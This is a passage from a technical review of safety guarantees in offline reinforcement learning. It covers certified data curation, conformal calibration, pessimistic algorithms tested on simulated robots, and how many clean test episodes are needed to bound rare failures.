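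The certificate applies to the training set, not to the policy trained on it. On the Swimmer task, 14.5 per cent of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well below the 25 per cent limit, but the policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. Policies trained to imitate only safe trajectories still exceeded the budget on three of twenty tasks. Five of the twenty came from a second set of simulations, and the curation method stayed within budget on all five.

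Haroon and Fleming also ran the finished policies and counted the episodes that went over budget. With episodes pooled across the fifteen tasks, their bound on the probability of going over budget was 22.4 per cent for the curated policies, 24.3 per cent for imitation of all truly safe trajectories and 62.7 per cent for imitation of the whole dataset. So a policy that passes on most tasks when judged by average cost may still go over budget in a substantial share of episodes.

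A certified selection can also help other algorithms. CDT exceeded the budget on the two certified navigation tasks when trained on all the data, but stayed within it in all 36 runs when trained on selections from the four certified tasks. With a looser limit of 40 per cent unsafe trajectories, CDT exceeded the budget on at least one selection for every navigation task, because it favours high-return trajectories, which tend to be the unsafe ones.

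The bound covers a joint event:

Pr(the method issues a certificate and the unsafe share exceeds α) ≤ δ.

If certificates are rare, most of them can be wrong. On the Ant task, fewer than 1 per cent of random label draws led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were false. The share of certificates that are false is at most δ divided by the chance of certification. With 200 labels, the chance of certification is about 66 per cent on PointGoal1 and 23 per cent on HalfCheetah, so the upper limits on the share of false certificates are about 15 and 43 per cent. About 360 labels would raise the chance of certification on PointGoal1 to 90 per cent.

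### Other certificates for single runs and decisions

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) certifies whole policies for industrial plants. Its method predicts from stress tests whether a policy fails in more than 5 per cent of operating scenarios, then deploys it, rejects it or abstains. The chance that it deploys a policy above this limit is at most 10 per cent, so the chance that it deploys a policy which then fails in the next scenario is at most about 15 per cent. In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4 per cent of deployed policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best alternative.

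This guarantee assumes that the new policy is exchangeable with the 500 policies used for calibration. A developer who trains many policies and submits the most promising one breaks that assumption. *Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) uses a more direct test, in which the developer freezes the policy, runs it for independent episodes and computes an exact binomial limit on its failure rate. Choosing between several policies then requires fresh episodes or a correction.

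For single treatment decisions, *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) bounds the probability that the policy treats a person who would have done better untreated. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the method uses observable stand-ins for harm. For example, if outcomes are either good or bad, a treated patient who did well cannot have been harmed. With data from a randomised experiment, the bound holds for any sample size and does not require a correct model of outcomes.

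A warning system can be calibrated with far fewer failures. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person stops a robot's run when it becomes unsafe, and the system then warns whenever the robot's state is close enough to one of the recorded failures. Nine failures are enough to limit missed warnings to 10 per cent of unsafe runs, and 99 are enough for 1 per cent. The guarantee does not limit how often runs become unsafe or the number of false alarms. If 1 per cent of runs are unsafe and the system misses a tenth of them, one run in 1,000 becomes unsafe without a warning.

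Conformal calibration does not always produce a bound on failures. Upadhyay's method, UNIQ, uses it only to put uncertainty estimates for different tasks on the same scale.

### How many labels a small target takes

The table shows the smallest numbers of labelled records that can meet a target, assuming that none of them contains a failure.

| Method | Target of one in 1,000 | Target of one in a million |
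|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 999 | 999,999 |
| Learn then Test, δ = 0.05 | 2,995 | 3.0 million |
| Conformal Policy Control, largest weight 10 | about 10,000 | about 10 million |
| Certified Safety Curation, δ = 0.1, very large dataset | 2,302 | 2.3 million |

The figures for Conformal Policy Control leave out the stability term. They also assume that the safe policy already meets the target. By the rule of three, confirming this would take about three million clean records. For Certified Safety Curation, all the labels must come from the selected trajectories. With about 30 labels, as in the experiments, the test cannot certify an unsafe share below about 7 per cent, even if all 30 trajectories are safe. This largely explains why Haroon and Fleming obtained no certificates at a limit of 5 per cent. If the selection has fewer than a million trajectories, a limit of one in a million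 means that none may be unsafe, and certifying this requires labelling 90 per cent of the selection.

The tests need far fewer records than the theorems on return, and they do not require a known action gap or a complete class of Q-functions. But they must start from a good policy or a good way to score trajectories, and the labels must include the harm in question, such as deaths at home among the clinic's patients. If the environment changes after the records were collected, the guarantee may no longer hold, however many labels there were.

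## Experiments that measured failures as well as returns

The usual test of a pessimistic method is its average score on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot data. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026), for example, used D4RL to test whether choosing actions by a lower confidence bound improves two other offline algorithms. An average score doesn't show whether a robot fell over, so experiments that also report falls, costs or the worst episodes are more informative about catastrophes.

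### Robots trained on the wrong rewards

Under the survival-instinct theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic policy rarely leaves the data. Li and colleagues tested this theorem of theirs on two simulated robots that can fall, a hopper and a two-legged walker. Both normally earn reward for staying upright and moving forward. The researchers replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained each algorithm ten times on each dataset and ran each finished policy for 50 episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

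The table shows the average length of an episode, which normally ends early only if the robot falls. The ATAC algorithm trains the policy against a deliberately pessimistic value estimate.

| Robot and source of data | Algorithm | Recorded data | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained policy | ATAC | 457 | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Hopper, half-trained policy | CQL | 457 | 851 | 595 | 447 | 962 |
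| Hopper, random actions | ATAC | 22 | 79 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| Walker, half-trained policy | ATAC | 840 | 977 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |
| Walker, half-trained policy | CQL | 840 | 991 | 105 | 87 | 322 |
| Walker, random actions | ATAC | 20 | 228 | 231 | 150 | 215 |

With negated rewards, the hopper robot usually receives a negative reward for each step it stays upright, so an algorithm that could experiment would learn to fall immediately. ATAC kept the hopper upright because the researchers had deleted the recorded falls, leaving no data on what happens after one. ATAC's settings allowed the estimated value of that unknown outcome to drop to twice the worst possible return, so staying upright had a higher estimated value than falling, despite the negative rewards.

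Even with the true reward, deleting the falls from the hopper data collected with random actions increased how long ATAC lasted from 79 steps to 567. On the data from a half-trained policy, the increase was only from 808 to 840. Li and colleagues did not train on wrong rewards with the falls left in. In that case, their theory would allow a policy to stay within the data by falling over.

A policy can avoid falling, the failure that matters here, and still have a large suboptimality gap. On hopper data from many different policies, PSPI kept the robot upright for all 1,000 steps with either the true or the negated reward. It scored 101 with the true reward and 31 with the negated one, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

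The effect did not hold in several cases. On the walker data from random actions, ATAC's robot still fell after about 150 to 230 steps, whatever the reward. On the data from the half-trained walker, CQL with wrong rewards fell far sooner than the policy that had produced the data. Episodes with a third robot, the half-cheetah, never end early, so its data contain no link between good behaviour and long episodes. With wrong rewards, the algorithms mostly did no better than imitation on this robot.

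The researchers also used the true score to choose how pessimistic each algorithm should be, separately for each dataset and each wrong reward. Someone with only the wrong reward could not do this. They chose each setting using two training runs and reported results from ten new ones. Reporting on new runs limits the bias, but with only two runs to choose from, a setting can look good by luck. In one case, PSPI's hopper lasted 925 steps in the tuning runs and 546 in the final runs.

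### How the recording ends

The effect of how the data were collected is clearer in a small grid world, where an agent has 20 steps to reach a key while avoiding lava. The true reward is 1 for the key, −1 for lava and −0.01 for every other step. Li and colleagues recorded 500 episodes: 100 followed the best path to the key and 400 went into the lava. Recording stopped when the agent touched the lava but continued to the end if it reached the key.

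An imitator that took the most common action in each state walked into the lava and earned −1.19. PEVI reached the key and earned 0.92, the best possible return, whether it was given the true reward or any of the three wrong ones. The researchers had changed PEVI's lower limit on values from zero to a number below any return the agent could obtain, and PEVI gave this value to any state with no recorded next action, including the lava. If the limit had stayed at zero, every action would have tied when all rewards were zero.

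The penalty for scarce records did not contribute to this success, because each action in the grid world always has the same result. The penalty could even have caused harm. If the recording had continued after the lava, with all 400 episodes ending in the same way, the path into the lava would have had four times as many records as the path to the key, and so half the penalty at each step. With zero rewards, PEVI would then have chosen the lava.

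Li and colleagues made a similar change to 15 tasks for a simulated robot arm. They ended an episode when the arm reached its goal and marked that state as permanent, while failed attempts ran out of time after 500 steps. ATAC and PSPI trained with wrong rewards then generally did as well as imitation or better. Without the change, every episode would have lasted 500 steps, and the researchers do not expect that the data would have helped in general.

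For a real dataset, then, it matters who stopped the recording and why. If the records continue normally after an accident, pessimism alone does not lead the algorithm to avoid such accidents.

### Training on records with no violations

Li and colleagues also tested ATAC and PSPI on 16 navigation datasets from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks that assign a cost to unsafe behaviour. They deleted every transition with a cost above zero, trained each algorithm three times and compared the average cost with a budget of about 34 per episode. ATAC stayed within the budget on nine of the 16 tasks and PSPI on six. The best specialised method for each task, which used the full data and knew the budget, stayed within it on seven.

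This is a respectable result for algorithms trained without cost information. But if its assumptions hold, the theorem predicts almost no violations with such data, and every average cost was at least half the budget, or about 17 per episode. On the four tasks in which a robot moves in a circle, the costs were 2.4 to 6 times the budget. The experiment doesn't show which assumption failed. The neural networks may not have been pessimistic enough, or the filtered data may have left no safe way to complete the task.

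The researchers chose each algorithm's settings by looking at its true cost and reward, so these figures may be slightly flattering too.

### The worst tenth of episodes

In an early experiment, Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021) measured how much risk-averse training improves the worst episodes. Their paper, *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the ORAAC algorithm and tested it with CVaR at the 10 per cent level as its objective.

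The experiments added random penalties to the rewards in D4RL. At each step above a speed limit, the half-cheetah had a 10 per cent chance of losing 70 points, which represented a breakdown. When they leaned too far, the walker had the same chance of losing 30 points and the hopper of losing 50. Leaning further made them fall, which ended the episode.

For each dataset, the researchers trained every method five times on the same records and ran each policy for 100 episodes. The table gives the average return over all episodes, then over the worst tenth. The risk-neutral version of ORAAC has the same design but maximises the mean return. BEAR is also risk-neutral.

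| Robot and source of data | ORAAC | Risk-neutral version | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, half-trained policy | 331 / 214 | 341 / 66 | 312 / 15 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 1,180 / 595 | 1,010 / 556 | 557 / 44 |
| Walker, half-trained policy | 1,282 / 751 | 308 / 31 | 1,318 / 517 |
| Walker, expert | 2,006 / 1,172 | 1,870 / 773 | 1,783 / 1,017 |
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 1,482 / 1,416 | 1,098 / 1,008 | 1,575 / 1,252 |
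| Hopper, expert | 1,385 / 980 | 783 / 606 | 1,180 / 852 |

The top row shows most clearly that methods with similar mean returns can have very different tails. ORAAC's risk-neutral version earned ten points more than ORAAC on average, but less than a third as much in the worst episodes. BEAR had the highest mean on the half-trained walker and hopper data, but a worse tail than ORAAC on both. On the expert half-cheetah data, the tails of ORAAC and its risk-neutral version differ by much less than the variation between training runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

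ORAAC also had a higher mean than its risk-neutral version on the other five datasets, partly because a fall ends the episode and the agent loses the rest of its reward. On the half-trained walker data, ORAAC's episodes lasted 397 steps on average, compared with 249 for the risk-neutral version. Avoiding falls largely meant earning more reward here, whereas the courier firm had to choose between a fast route and a safe one.

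When the researchers removed the part of ORAAC that imitates the recorded actions, its mean return on half-cheetah data from a half-trained policy fell to −52. A risk-averse objective did not help when the value estimates behind it were wrong. This supports the view that an offline learner needs to be cautious about missing data as well as chance.

These penalties were not rare, however. A half-cheetah that spends 22 steps above the speed limit has a 90 per cent chance of receiving at least one penalty, and it keeps running afterwards. A breakdown with a probability of one in 1,000 per episode would have a 61 per cent chance of not appearing in any of the 500 test episodes. The worst tenth of episodes can also look similar whether or not the training data include such an event.

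Armengol Urpí and colleagues also tested their policies regularly during training and kept the one with the best returns in the lower tail. A hospital could not choose a treatment policy this way without trying the rejected policies on patients.

### Average cost and a budget

Recent work on safe offline reinforcement learning mostly reports cost as a fraction of a budget, and counts a policy as safe if that fraction is at most 1 on average. Keswani and colleagues tested FOCAL, the method that filters actions by estimated hazard, on 26 driving and robot tasks. They used budgets of 5 or 10 per episode, with three training runs and 20 episodes per run. Koirala and colleagues tested their method, LSPC, on the same 26 tasks and two more, and averaged the results over three budgets and three runs.

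| Method | Tasks within budget, of 26 (Keswani) | Tasks within budget, of 28 (Koirala) |
|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 26 | not tested |
| FISOR, which also estimates which states are feasible | 26 | 28 |
| LSPC | 15 | 28 |
| Imitation of safe trajectories only | not tested | 24 |
| CPQ | 12 | 17 |
| CDT | 10 | 18 |
| COptiDICE | 2 | not tested |
| Imitation of all trajectories | 0 | not tested |

The two methods that try to identify feasible states have the best record, and copying the whole dataset has the worst. This is reasonable evidence that estimating future hazards helps prevent common violations. CPQ's totals are less impressive than they look, because they include all nine driving tasks, on which it was safe but earned almost no reward.

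LSPC's results show how much a pass depends on the budget. On CarGoal1, a navigation task, LSPC passed Koirala and colleagues' test with a cost of 0.40 times the budget, or about 14 per episode if they used the benchmark's standard budgets of 20, 40 and 80. It failed Keswani and colleagues' test with a lower cost, about 12, because the budget was only 10 and the cost was 1.17 times that.

Averaging over training runs can also hide a bad policy. On CarGoal2, a harder version of the same task, FOCAL's average cost was 0.65 times the budget, with a standard deviation of 1.10 across the three runs. Because costs can't be negative, those figures are possible only if one run's cost was about 1.9 times the budget and the other two were close to zero. A company that trains a single policy might get one like the first, yet the task counts as a success because the average is below the budget.

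Haroon and Fleming's count of over-budget episodes showed that even a single policy's average cost is weak evidence of how many episodes go over budget. Average episode lengths have the same limitation. ATAC's hopper, trained with zero rewards on data from a half-trained policy, lasted an average of 999.7 out of 1,000 steps over 500 episodes. The shortfall totals about 150 steps, which could come from one fall at step 850 or 15 falls at step 990.

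### What a clean test would rule out

The table shows how high the failure rate could still be, at 95 per cent confidence, if each of these tests had recorded no failures. The third column applies to one trained policy. The last column applies to the training procedure and shows what share of training runs could produce a bad policy even if none of the tested policies was bad.

| Test | Episodes per policy | Failure rate still possible | Training runs | Share of bad runs still possible |
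|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, hopper and walker | 50 | 5.8% | 10 | 26% |
| Armengol Urpí and colleagues | 100 | 3.0% | 5 | 45% |
| Keswani and colleagues | 20 | 13.9% | 3 | 63% |

Pooling the episodes gives a tighter upper limit on the average failure rate of the tested policies. For 500 episodes without a failure, the limit is 0.6 per cent, which is still 6,000 times a target of one in a million.

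All the training runs for a given task also used the same dataset and differed only in the random numbers used during training. They therefore can't be used to estimate δ, the probability that a theorem's guarantee fails for the sampled dataset. That would require collecting a new dataset for each run.

Small tests are much better at exposing frequent failures than rare ones. If a policy fails in one episode out of ten, 29 episodes give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Small tests can also show whether a mechanism works in practice, as Kumar and colleagues' comparison of predicted and actual values did for CQL. The hopper and grid-world experiments are convincing evidence that pessimism can keep a policy within its data, and the Safety Gymnasium results are equally convincing evidence that this does not reliably prevent violations.

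Much larger tests would be feasible in simulation. Keswani and colleagues report that FOCAL takes 1.43 seconds to run 1,000 steps of a walking task, including the simulation. Three million episodes of that length would take about 50 days on one machine, or half a day on a hundred. If none contained a failure, the policy's failure rate in that simulator would be at most about one in a million.

The result would not carry over to a real robot if the simulator left out a hazard, such as a worn joint or a wet floor. All the experiments described here took place in simulators. Comparable evidence from deployment would require counts of failures, episodes and human takeovers, all collected under an unchanged policy. The takeovers need counting because the failure count would leave out any crash that a supervisor prevented.
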